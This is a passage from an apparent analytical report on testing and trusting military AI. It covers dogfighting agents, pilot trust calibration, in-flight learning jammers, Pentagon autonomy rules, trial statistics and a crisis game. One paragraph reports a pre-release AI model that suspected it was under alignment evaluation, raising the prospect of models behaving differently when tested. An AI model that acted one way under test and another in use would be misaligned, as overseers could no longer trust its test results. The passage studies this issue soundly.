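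In Europe, Helsing's Centaur flew in the Gripen E in 2025. Helsing's claim about decades of virtual experience resembles Aviation Week's claim that Falco, at barely a year old, had the equivalent of 30 years in the F-16. But Falco's developers credited its robustness to the variety of its practice against a league of 102 AI opponents with different rewards and ways of flying. Helsing's figure doesn't show how varied Centaur's practice was.

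The US Air Force intends to use autonomy in its collaborative combat aircraft, drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said that ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with the drones, on which the service plans to spend billions of dollars. The X-62A's crew could feel the aircraft move and switch off the software, but a drone has no safety pilot. The person responsible for it may be in another cockpit, busy with their own fight and dependent on a radio link that an enemy is trying to jam. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," Kendall said, though he accepted that people could supervise. If he is right, people will have to make most of their judgements before the fight, when they decide whether to send the drone.

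### Trust, and the right amount of it

DARPA wanted pilots to hand the dogfight to the software and turn to larger tasks, such as directing several aircraft. A pilot who keeps checking on the software can't do that. So the programme flew test pilots in L-29s, which are two-seat training jets. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School also held a simulator event to see how well pilots and software agreed, and DARPA planned X-62A flights for later that year to study "trust calibration".

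Physiological signs could reveal when pilots say they trust a system but don't. The signs are ambiguous, though, because hard turns strain the body whether the pilot or the AI is flying, and a pilot may be tense about his other tasks.

Even a perfect measurement of a pilot's trust in the software would not show whether that trust is well calibrated. A pilot may be calm because the software is reliable or because he has not noticed that it is failing. To tell which, researchers must compare his trust with the software's performance in the same situations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program handles 98 per cent of head-on passes safely but only 62 per cent of defensive fights near the ground. Researchers would compare a pilot's estimate of the success rate in each situation with the actual rate.

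| Situation | Actual success | Pilot A's estimate | Pilot B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on pass | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Defence near the ground | 62% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A questionnaire that measured only overall trust would show that both pilots trust the software equally, and by exactly the right amount. Yet Pilot B knows when the software is likely to fail, while Pilot A will tend to take over when he should leave it alone, and leave it alone when it is about to hit the ground.

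ACE's public statements mostly treat more trust as success. Javorsek said after the 2020 match that he would be satisfied if it convinced even a couple of pilots that Falco was making smart decisions. This was a reasonable aim then, because many pilots were sceptical. But the Patriot crews of 2003 would have scored well on a measure of trust alone, because they trusted their system a great deal, even though they knew too little about when it went wrong.

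### Handlers instead of users

Working with a system for a long time is one way to learn when to worry about it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems roughly as dog handlers treat their dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, and even a trained dog may disobey, but a good handler develops a feel for what the dog will do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks people can get to know software in a similar way, much as a tank commander may sense that something is wrong with his vehicle before he can say what.

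In practice, this would give handlers a job at every stage of a system's life:

1. During training, they watch the system learn, study its data and mistakes, and actively try to trick or break it.
2. In the field, they decide whether conditions are safe enough to "take off the leash", and they bear responsibility for the result.
3. After a mission, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

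Wood also draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish several kinds of trust. People who trust a system may believe that it is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. A weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. A handler who had seen only its hit rate would have grounds to think it reliable, but not to think it ethical.

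Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. Networked weapons can share an error, whereas one dog's error doesn't spread to other dogs. Software doesn't panic, but an enemy can jam it or corrupt its training data. Soldiers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot.

Familiarity may also produce trust faster than it produces accurate predictions. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting them. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because an owner who trusts a dog and misjudges it can get bitten. Wood answers that handlers also need some technical knowledge. That seems right, but the paper leaves open the empirical question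 of whether familiarity and technical knowledge together would make a soldier more like Pilot B than Pilot A.

### When the dog changes overnight

Unlike dogs, which change slowly, software can change between flights. Wood says little about updates beyond giving handlers a say in retraining.

Suppose a program has a dangerous quirk that shows up on average once in 100 flights. A handler who works with the same version for 300 flights has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If engineers replace the version every 20 flights, the chance of seeing it before the next replacement falls to 18 per cent. Even if the handler sees the quirk, the next version may no longer have it and may have a different one.

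Falco shows how familiarity with an AI pilot can go out of date. In earlier rounds, Heron's programs flew below the minimum altitude almost half the time when they were on the defensive. Heron trained them out of this before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger flew low, apparently hoping Falco would repeat the old mistake, but Falco stayed above the limit. Anyone who had spent months with the earlier versions but missed the last few weeks of training would have expected Falco to crash.

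A handler who had been present for those weeks would have known better, so this example partly supports Wood. A feel for how the system behaves goes out of date fastest. Knowing what the engineers changed, and what they were trying to fix, should carry over better from one version to the next. But to learn this, handlers have to work closely with the developers, which is possible for a test squadron and much harder for a front-line unit that receives a new version overnight.

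An AI pilot's behaviour can change without retraining. Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin ran the same network on two types of graphics processor and found that its outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands a second, these differences built up enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Wood suggests that handlers could move the same program between expendable aircraft to avoid becoming attached to any one machine. The Lockheed Martin results suggest that the program's behaviour would need checking after such a move too.

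Software has some advantages over dogs here. The five fights between Falco and Banger took ten minutes in total, so at that rate a handler could watch 300 simulated fights in about ten hours. Copies of a program also behave much more alike than dogs do. If 50 handlers each flew 20 missions with the same version and shared their notes, they would almost certainly come across the one-in-100 quirk. But simulated fights would miss whatever appears only in real flight, and a colleague's note is a poor substitute for the intuition Wood has in mind.

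Air forces could test how well handlers can still predict an AI pilot after an update. Before the new version flies, handlers would watch recorded situations, predict what it will do in each, and then see what it chose. If they made far more wrong predictions than before the update, they would need more time with the new version, regardless of how the software scored on its own tests. They might need much more time, since practice did not noticeably improve participants' predictions in the study by Anderson and colleagues.

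## Jammers that learn during a mission

An AI pilot's software normally stays the same from take-off to landing, so a handler can study each version on the ground. The software in jammers, which disrupt radars and radios, may change during a mission. For more than a decade, the American military has funded research into jammers that can learn by trial and error how to disrupt an unfamiliar radar.

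### How jamming works

A radar sends pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. The waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second (*c*), so an echo that returns after time *t* came from a distance of *ct* ÷ 2. For example, an echo that returns after 200 millionths of a second came from an object 30 kilometres away.

*Introduction to Electronic Warfare Modeling and Simulation* stresses that a jammer always acts on the receiver, never on the transmitter. The simplest method is to drown out the radar echo with noise. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* distinguishes spot jamming, which concentrates power on one frequency, from barrage jamming, which spreads it across many. A 1,000-watt jammer that covers 100 channels evenly has only ten watts for each.

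In deception jamming, a subtler method, the jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy. If the radar accepts a copy that arrives 10 millionths of a second after the real echo, it will place the aircraft 1.5 kilometres too far away.

### Why a library of signals fails

The best jamming technique depends on the radar, so the jammer has to identify the radar first. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes this as "a memory game". A receiver measures features of the signal, such as its frequency and pulse length, and looks for a match in a library of known radars. This worked well when a radar's hardware fixed its signal. For example, Britain's Chain Home network, which became the first operational military radar in 1938, was wired to send 25 pulses a second.

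In a software-defined radar, software controls most of what the wiring used to fix. The radar can create signals that nobody has recorded and switch between them in seconds, or even from one pulse to the next. Vedula and colleagues compare it to a synthesizer that can imitate any instrument in the orchestra. The hardware still leaves faint traces in the signals, but using them to identify the radar reliably often takes months or years.

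Libraries change too slowly to keep up with the most agile radars. In a study they finished in 2021, Vedula and colleagues concluded that aircraft need a new response to these radars within seconds or minutes. The specialists they interviewed said that an update to the library typically took six months to write and that testing an update for the F-16 took another twelve, though an emergency change could go faster.

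Specialists call a jammer "adaptive" if it uses prewritten rules to handle foreseeable variations in a known signal. They call a jammer that can retrain during use "cognitive," although it is adaptive in the strongest sense.

### The learning loop

DARPA began work on cognitive jamming in 2010 and started two main programmes. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) targeted radars, and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) targeted wireless communications. DARPA's summary of ARC describes the first four steps below. Karen Haigh, an engineer who has worked on such systems for several defence companies, adds the fifth in a talk, *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026).

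1. **Detect.** The system picks out an unknown signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral ones around it.
2. **Characterise.** It estimates what the transmitter is doing and whether it poses a threat.
3. **Respond.** It generates a countermeasure and transmits it.
4. **Estimate the effect.** It looks for changes in what the enemy transmits.
5. **Adjust.** It updates the result it expects from each countermeasure and chooses again.

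A jammer that learns during a mission uses reinforcement learning, but it may get only a few attempts before a missile arrives, whereas KataGo learned from millions of games. Haigh suggests building in what engineers already know about physics and radar, so that the system can learn something from a single observation. She also suggests training a large neural network before the mission and retraining only its last layer in flight, which takes far less data and computing.

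### Tests and fielded equipment

BLADE flew in February 2016. Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016) reports that an aircraft had to jam communications systems about which its software had almost no prior information. Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, called the test successful but declined to give a success rate. Lockheed Martin (2016), one of the contractors, said that BLADE countered threats in "minutes, not months".

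DARPA planned a flight demonstration of ARC for 2018. Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports that BAE Systems, which worked on ARC, said its version had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment. In such a test, the simulated threat can react to the jamming.

Official documents since then mostly describe what equipment is supposed to do. The Department of Defense's *IDECM SAR DEC 2022* says that ARC will help the jammer on the Navy's F/A-18 fighter deal with radars missing from its library. According to Janes, the Navy says that an upgrade to its dedicated jamming aircraft, the EA-18G Growler, uses machine learning against unknown radars. That description would also fit a network that engineers trained on the ground and then froze, so the upgrade may not learn in flight.

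Published test results provide less evidence. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found reliability problems in the Growler's new jamming pod, which the Navy deployed in July 2024 before operational testing had finished. That finding doesn't show whether the pod chooses good responses. Another jamming aircraft, the EA-37B, completed its operational tests in July 2025, but DOT&E's *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost* says the assessment of the aircraft's effectiveness will be classified.

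Manufacturers claim more than the officials do. BAE told FlightGlobal that it was "incrementally testing and fielding" cognitive functions for the F-15's electronic warfare system. Singsit (2026) reported in July, in *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*, that the two companies had announced the first live flight trial of a system called DiSCO. By contrast, the electronic warfare journal JED (2026) lists cognitive processing in the F-16's new suite only as a provision for future expansion.

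Learning jammers have flown, and the Pentagon has planned to put the research into service, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any front-line jammer routinely retrains itself in combat. In JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), Haigh warned that institutional barriers were slowing adoption.

### Decisions in milliseconds

A jammer's operator has far less time than a Patriot crew. Haigh says that cognitive radio and radar systems have to decide within milliseconds or faster. At one decision per millisecond, a system would make 2,000 decisions in the two seconds an operator might take to notice an odd choice. Haigh also says that a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings. If 1,000 settings had only two positions each, there would be 2^1000 combinations, or about 10^301, far more than the number of positions in Go.

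Tilghman did not think this mattered much. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he argued that jammers could be fully autonomous within set limits, because they are not lethal and a bad decision can be "corrected almost immediately". That is reasonable when a jammer briefly fails to block a radio conversation, but less convincing when it is protecting an aircraft from a missile. Haigh warns that an enemy radar's rare modes "may be lethal before we have multiple observations".

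Fast correction also requires the system to detect its mistake. The operator could watch the jammer's own estimate of its success, but that could be as badly wrong as KataGo's. Mistakes may also be harder to detect in a jammer because it may not receive a definite result, as KataGo did at the end of each game.

### Watching the enemy's radar from outside

An electronic warfare system protecting its own aircraft's radio from an enemy jammer gets direct feedback because it can check whether the radio works, Josh Niedzwiecki of BAE told Defense News. But a jammer attacking an enemy radar can't see the enemy's screen. DARPA's *Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare* describes the same limit for attacks on communications, where the software had to use changes it could observe over the air to assess the damage.

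These changes are ambiguous. A radar may stop transmitting because jamming has made it useless, because its crew fear an anti-radiation missile, or because another radar has taken over. Successful jamming may also cause no visible change. RF Globalnet (2023) describes a subtle form of radio jamming in which the receiver stays silent and everything looks normal, so operators often assume their equipment is faulty. The attacker would see no reaction and might abandon a technique that was working.

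The radar may also be learning, and from better information than the jammer has. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) describes a radar that uses reinforcement learning to choose its response to jamming. Its reward depends partly on the strength of the wanted signal relative to interference and noise, which a radar can measure in its own receiver.

### How a jammer can settle on a useless response

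Suppose a radar is tracking an aircraft whose jammer can respond in two ways. It can send noise, which is useless because the radar changes frequency to avoid it. Or it can create a false echo 1.5 kilometres behind the aircraft, which fools the radar and would probably make a missile miss. The jammer cannot observe whether either response works, so its designers chose a score based on something it can observe. The score is 1 if the radar's beam moves off the aircraft within two seconds and 0 if it stays.

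The radar is following several aircraft, so its beam moves off half the time even when the noise has no effect. The false echo lies in the same direction as the real aircraft, only farther away, so a radar that tracks the false echo keeps pointing at the aircraft. The beam might then move off only 20 per cent of the time.

The jammer rates both responses at 0.5 to begin with. It tries each once and afterwards uses whichever has the higher rating, updating that rating after every attempt:

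new rating = old rating + 0.2 × (score − old rating).

| Attempt | Response | What the radar does | Score | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | Avoids the noise, then checks another aircraft | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | False echo | Tracks the false echo | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Noise | Avoids the noise and keeps tracking the aircraft | 0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | Noise | Avoids the noise, then checks another aircraft | 1 | 0.58 |

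Over a longer mission, the rating for noise would fluctuate around 0.5. It would sometimes dip low enough for the jammer to try the false echo again, but those attempts would tend to push the false echo's rating down towards 0.2, so more practice would strengthen the mistake. The log would show noise succeeding about half the time, and a pilot who trusted the log would think he had some protection when he had none.

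The designers could have the jammer compare each response with doing nothing. The beam moves off half the time with either noise or no jamming, so the comparison would correctly show that noise has no effect. But the false echo would look 30 percentage points worse than doing nothing, so the jammer still wouldn't choose it.

Engineers on a test range could find the error by recording what the radar's receiver displays, but in combat only the enemy has that record. An enemy who guessed the scoring rule could turn the beam away on purpose whenever the jammer used a harmless technique.

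### Testing a system that will change

Even if the engineers fix the score and the jammer passes its tests, the jammer may behave differently an hour into the flight because it keeps learning. Haigh therefore argues that testers must check the learning process instead of the finished model. They would measure how quickly the system learns, how much data it needs and how it performs in unexpected situations.

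Learning during a mission can change which jammer looks stronger. For example, jammer A might defeat 70 per cent of unfamiliar radars on its first attempt and never improve, while jammer B defeats 40 per cent on its first attempt and 90 per cent by its tenth. A test of first attempts would favour A. B would be better for a long patrol at a safe distance, but not for an aircraft that might be shot down after the second attempt.

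Vedula and colleagues warn that, during testing, a cognitive system may learn the quirks of the testers' transmitters instead of those of the enemy radars they imitate. It would then do well on the test range by relying on quirks that the real radars don't have.

Copies of the same jammer could also come to behave differently. Vedula and colleagues point out that two aircraft exposed to different signals might learn to classify the same transmitter differently, one as a threat and the other not. They expect aircraft in formation to exchange data, which should reduce such differences but could also cause every aircraft to learn the same error.

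Haigh's suggestion of retraining only the last layer would help here, because most of the network would stay as it was when tested. Behaviour could still change a lot, since the last layer turns the earlier layers' output into a decision. After each jammer landed, the owner could also erase what it had learned. This would restore the version that passed the tests, but the jammer would lose whatever had worked against the enemy that day.

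### The pace of change in Ukraine

In Ukraine, people have done much of the adapting between missions. Both armies used many small radio-controlled drones and deployed jammers to cut the control links. Drone crews moved to other frequencies, and jammer operators followed. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't block, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Others carry onboard guidance, such as TAF Drones' "last mile" module, for when the link fails.

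These changes can make a weapon much weaker even though the weapon itself stays the same. A jammer that used to stop most radio-controlled drones can't cut the link to a drone controlled through a cable. It may still stop a drone with onboard guidance if it breaks the link before the operator has picked a target, but not afterwards. But onboard guidance gives the defender a reason to try smoke and decoys, which would do little against a radio link.

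Jamming can also help the side being jammed. JED mentions reports that Ukrainian forces hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres. Equipment from abroad may need changes before it is useful. The US Air Force worked with Denmark and Norway to reprogram the electronic warfare systems on F-16s bound for Ukraine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

It is hard to establish how long each measure stayed effective, partly because both armies have reason to hide which drones get through. The pace matters because new countermeasures can make test results out of date. If important countermeasures appeared at random, on average once every eight weeks (an invented rate), the chance that none appeared in *t* weeks would be e^(−*t*/8). A test result would then have a 22 per cent chance of still describing the contest after twelve weeks, and a 4 per cent chance after 26 weeks, roughly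 the time that Vedula and colleagues give for a typical library update.

If a supplier offers a defence ministry a drone with a high hit rate, the ministry should ask which jammers the drone faced and when. It should also ask how long the supplier took to respond the last time the enemy changed its equipment. In a war where the enemy changes equipment often, that response time may predict the drone's performance next month better than its current hit rate does.

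## The Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous weapons

A state with its own test ranges can test a weapon itself as well as question the supplier. The United States has published rules for such testing in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

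### What the directive requires

The directive's best-known rule requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where to send a drone, for how long and against what kind of target, since the rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

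The requirements for testing are more specific. Tests, together with training and doctrine, must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon

- works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- finishes each attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator;
- is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

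The first of these addresses a weakness of Go ratings, which reflect results against ordinary opponents and not against the one best suited to win. The directive also defines failure broadly, including human error, jamming and decoys as well as software bugs. But it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It leaves any numerical thresholds to later standards.

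### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before they enter service. Three officials must approve the weapon each time, including the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that testing covers possible enemy actions and that trained operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

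Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The table applies the exemptions to systems from earlier sections.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Border drone that chooses its own human targets | Yes | No exemption fits |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Probably not | Operators supervise it, and it defends people against incoming missiles |
| Jammer that learns in flight | Probably not | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
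| Software that recommends targets to a person | No | A person still selects the target |

Exempt weapons must still go through testing, but a weapon like the one that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could apparently enter service without those three officials' approval.

The last row has become the most disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software directing a strike may soon make the lethal decision. The paper recommends that the directive cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This change would prepare the rules for a more independent successor to Maven, but it would not have caught the error at Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision there.

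Outsiders know very little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through one. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. A rival can therefore read what American officials are supposed to check but can't find out the results. Supporters of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that its flowchart and new working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could complete, without adding major new limits on the weapons.

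### Weapons that change after approval

The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn. It deals with them through its rules on changes:

1. Before a weapon enters service, testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.
2. After the first operational tests, any further change needs enough testing to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features.
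3. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review.

This suits weapons that engineers update between missions, although people could disagree about what "substantially" means. An air force that retrained a drone every month for the same mission would probably have to test each version but not repeat the senior review.

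The retesting requirement is harder to apply to a weapon that learns in flight. If each adjustment counts as a change, the weapon would have to land and pass a test before using what it had learned. Otherwise, it can gradually become different from the version that passed. The officials could perhaps approve the learning process itself, which Haigh thinks testers should examine, and rely on the directive's requirement to monitor a weapon's surroundings and data after it enters service.

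Limits on time and area could help here, because engineers can put them in fixed code outside the learned policy. A drone whose code prevents it from leaving a ten-kilometre square will stay there however much its policy changes, provided its navigation system gives the correct position. It could still attack the wrong vehicle inside the square.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. Some of the new policy may stay secret anyway, because Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

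Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and require the weapons to record how they selected targets. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

### How many clean trials are enough?

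Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its uses. If the uses are independent, the chance of *n* in a row without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see *n* clean trials can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

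Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | More than 8 years |

The trials must also be free of failures. After a single failure, testers would need about 4,700 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a weapon that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

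Even a misidentification rate of 1 in 1,000 is not always low enough. At that rate, most of Patriot's alarms in the 2003 Iraq war would have been false. To show that a system would misidentify, on average, fewer than one of that war's 41,000 coalition flights, testers would need about 123,000 trials without an error.

Engineers don't need this many tests for much of a weapon's hardware, or for simple software. They can calculate the load at which a missile's fin will snap, for example, and confirm the calculation with a few tests near that load. But nobody can calculate in the same way where a learned policy will go wrong, so testers have to rely much more on counting failures over many trials.

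### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that testers run repeated, independent trials of the same weapon in conditions like those in which it will be used. For military AI, each of these assumptions can be false.

Updating a weapon weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Ten trials a day for a month can show a failure rate below 1 in 100. If engineers then install an update, strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. Earlier trials still provide some evidence if the update was small, but a small change to a network can have large effects. The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming makes this problem worse, although it is meant to let engineers correct dangerous behaviour quickly. A weapon that learns during its mission may never have been tested in its current state.

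**The trials take place in a simulator.** The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible", and a computer can run 3,000 trials overnight. These trials put an upper limit on the weapon's failure rate in the simulator. Suppose that one real encounter in 100 includes something the simulator lacks, such as glare from a wet road, and that the weapon fails in a fifth of those encounters. The weapon will fail in at least two of every 1,000 real uses, and even a billion simulated trials would not reveal those failures. Only real trials can measure the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, and testers can run only ten of those a day.

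**War differs from the test range.** A drone might fail once in 2,000 uses in clear air and once in 20 in fog. It would pass on a desert range without fog, but in a country where one mission in ten is flown in fog, it would fail about once in 180 uses, 11 times as often as on the range. Range trials also tend to be alike. If testers run 100 trials a day for 30 days, and every trial on a given day has the same weather and the same opponent, the 3,000 trials could provide little more information than 30 independent ones.

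General-purpose AI models can also suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results don't reliably show how it will behave in use.

**An enemy looks for the failures.** Suppose a weapon fails in only one in a million of the situations it could meet. A test of 3,000 random situations would miss the failure 99.7 per cent of the time. But an enemy who found it could try to recreate the situation in every battle, and the failure rate might then approach 100 per cent. Testers learn almost nothing about this risk from random trials, because it depends on how hard the enemy searches. They can measure it only by searching for failures themselves,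 as the researchers who attacked KataGo did. The directive rightly requires tests against adaptive adversaries, but it doesn't specify how long testers must keep trying to defeat the weapon.

### Fewer testers and more drones

The armed services do most of the testing themselves. DOT&E, the operational testing office, checks their work by setting standards, approving test plans for major programmes and judging whether the tests were realistic. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. According to Liang, the budget request the Pentagon made in 2026 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would meanwhile make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

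Spending on the weapons, by contrast, is rising. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The request for 2027 was about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

The group was an early step towards a larger organisation. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo issued two months later set a target for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. If the command succeeds in buying weapons faster, DOT&E will have to assess more of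 them with a smaller staff.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth had set out his priorities in an AI strategy for the department on 9 January 2026. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI, and it listed testing and certification among what could delay new systems. On the same day, he told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Suppliers often know their models' weaknesses better than anyone, so discouraging them from setting limits may also deprive the Pentagon of useful warnings about those weaknesses.

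In the June memorandum, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argued that America's competitors had kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also called for rigorous testing and required AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, so the official policy is to speed up adoption while maintaining assurance.

CSIS makes the fuller case for urgency. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. It recommends that American forces begin experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises. But its evidence about Russia is not entirely clear. It says in one place that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, and in another that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though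 Russia has come closest.

War produces trials faster than any test range can. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. If it used 200,000 a month, divided evenly among the types, each type would be used 500 times a month and 3,000 times in half a year. A popular type would reach 3,000 uses in days. These uses also involve real jamming and a real enemy. But people still steer most of the drones, a drone that disappears often leaves no record of why, and failures can harm soldiers or civilians.

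In a letter with questions about the planned revision of the American policy, Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. He also described how an enemy could gain by deliberately provoking an accident with an autonomous weapon, since the accident might lead an ally to withdraw American forces' access to bases or airspace. Ordinary testing could easily miss this motive for attack. A trick that worked once in 1,000 attempts would be too unreliable to win battles, but it might be enough to cause such an accident in the right country. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the 2027 defence bill.

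CSIS's proposal and Gallego's concerns are more compatible than they look. Experiments during military exercises would produce evidence without using an untested weapon in a war. But they can't replace tests designed to make the weapon fail, and a smaller DOT&E is less able to insist on such tests. The case for speed would be stronger if funding for testers were growing along with funding for drones.

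### Measuring readiness

The Pentagon commonly grades technology on a nine-level readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to a system proven in operations. A jet engine that reaches the top level should normally stay there, but an AI weapon might suddenly lose its readiness if engineers update it or the enemy buys different jammers.

The June memorandum called for an AI test range and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. It also distinguished reliability, which means performing without failure in given conditions, from robustness, which includes performing in conditions nobody intended. The 3 ÷ *n* formula can measure reliability, but measuring robustness requires tests designed to go beyond the expected conditions.

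The Senate committee's draft would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If a weapon has 50 near misses for every wrongful attack, and attacks wrongly once in 50,000 uses, it will have a near miss about once in 1,000 uses. Testers could then notice a problem after a few thousand uses instead of waiting for a wrongful attack. But an update could change the ratio, so a version with fewer near misses would not necessarily be safer.

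CSIS proposes analysing performance after each mission, so that commanders learn where a system fails as they gradually give it more autonomy. Combined with the other ideas, this could produce a record for each weapon, something like this invented one:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Installed nine days ago |
| Live trials of this version | 180 with no failures, so the rate could be as high as 1 in 60 |
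| Simulated trials | 2 million, with 3 failures |
| Conditions in live trials | Desert, daylight, light jamming |
| Attempts to defeat it | A separate team tried for two weeks, and one decoy worked |
| Near misses in service | 2 in 400 missions, both with the previous version |

Such a record would be less convenient than a single score, but it would help the person deciding whether to send the weapon. For example, a commander planning a night attack in a forest could see at once that no live trial had taken place in similar conditions.

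## Crisis games in which the rival's AI is unknown

A government rarely sees the test record of a rival's weapon, but in a crisis it must still decide how to respond to that weapon. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis to see what difference better information would have made, so they have used games and surveys.

### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game that CSIS ran in two sessions in early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players made decisions for Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

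CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both groups had the same goals, faced the same events and saw the same estimate of the military balance. Only their intelligence about Purple's AI differed. One group knew how capable Purple's AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how far its leaders and forces relied on it.

Purple followed a script that escalated whatever the players did, though they didn't know this:

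1. A crisis breaks out between Purple and Orange. Each player picks three responses from a menu of 24, which has six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options. CSIS graded the options from 1 (mildest) to 6.
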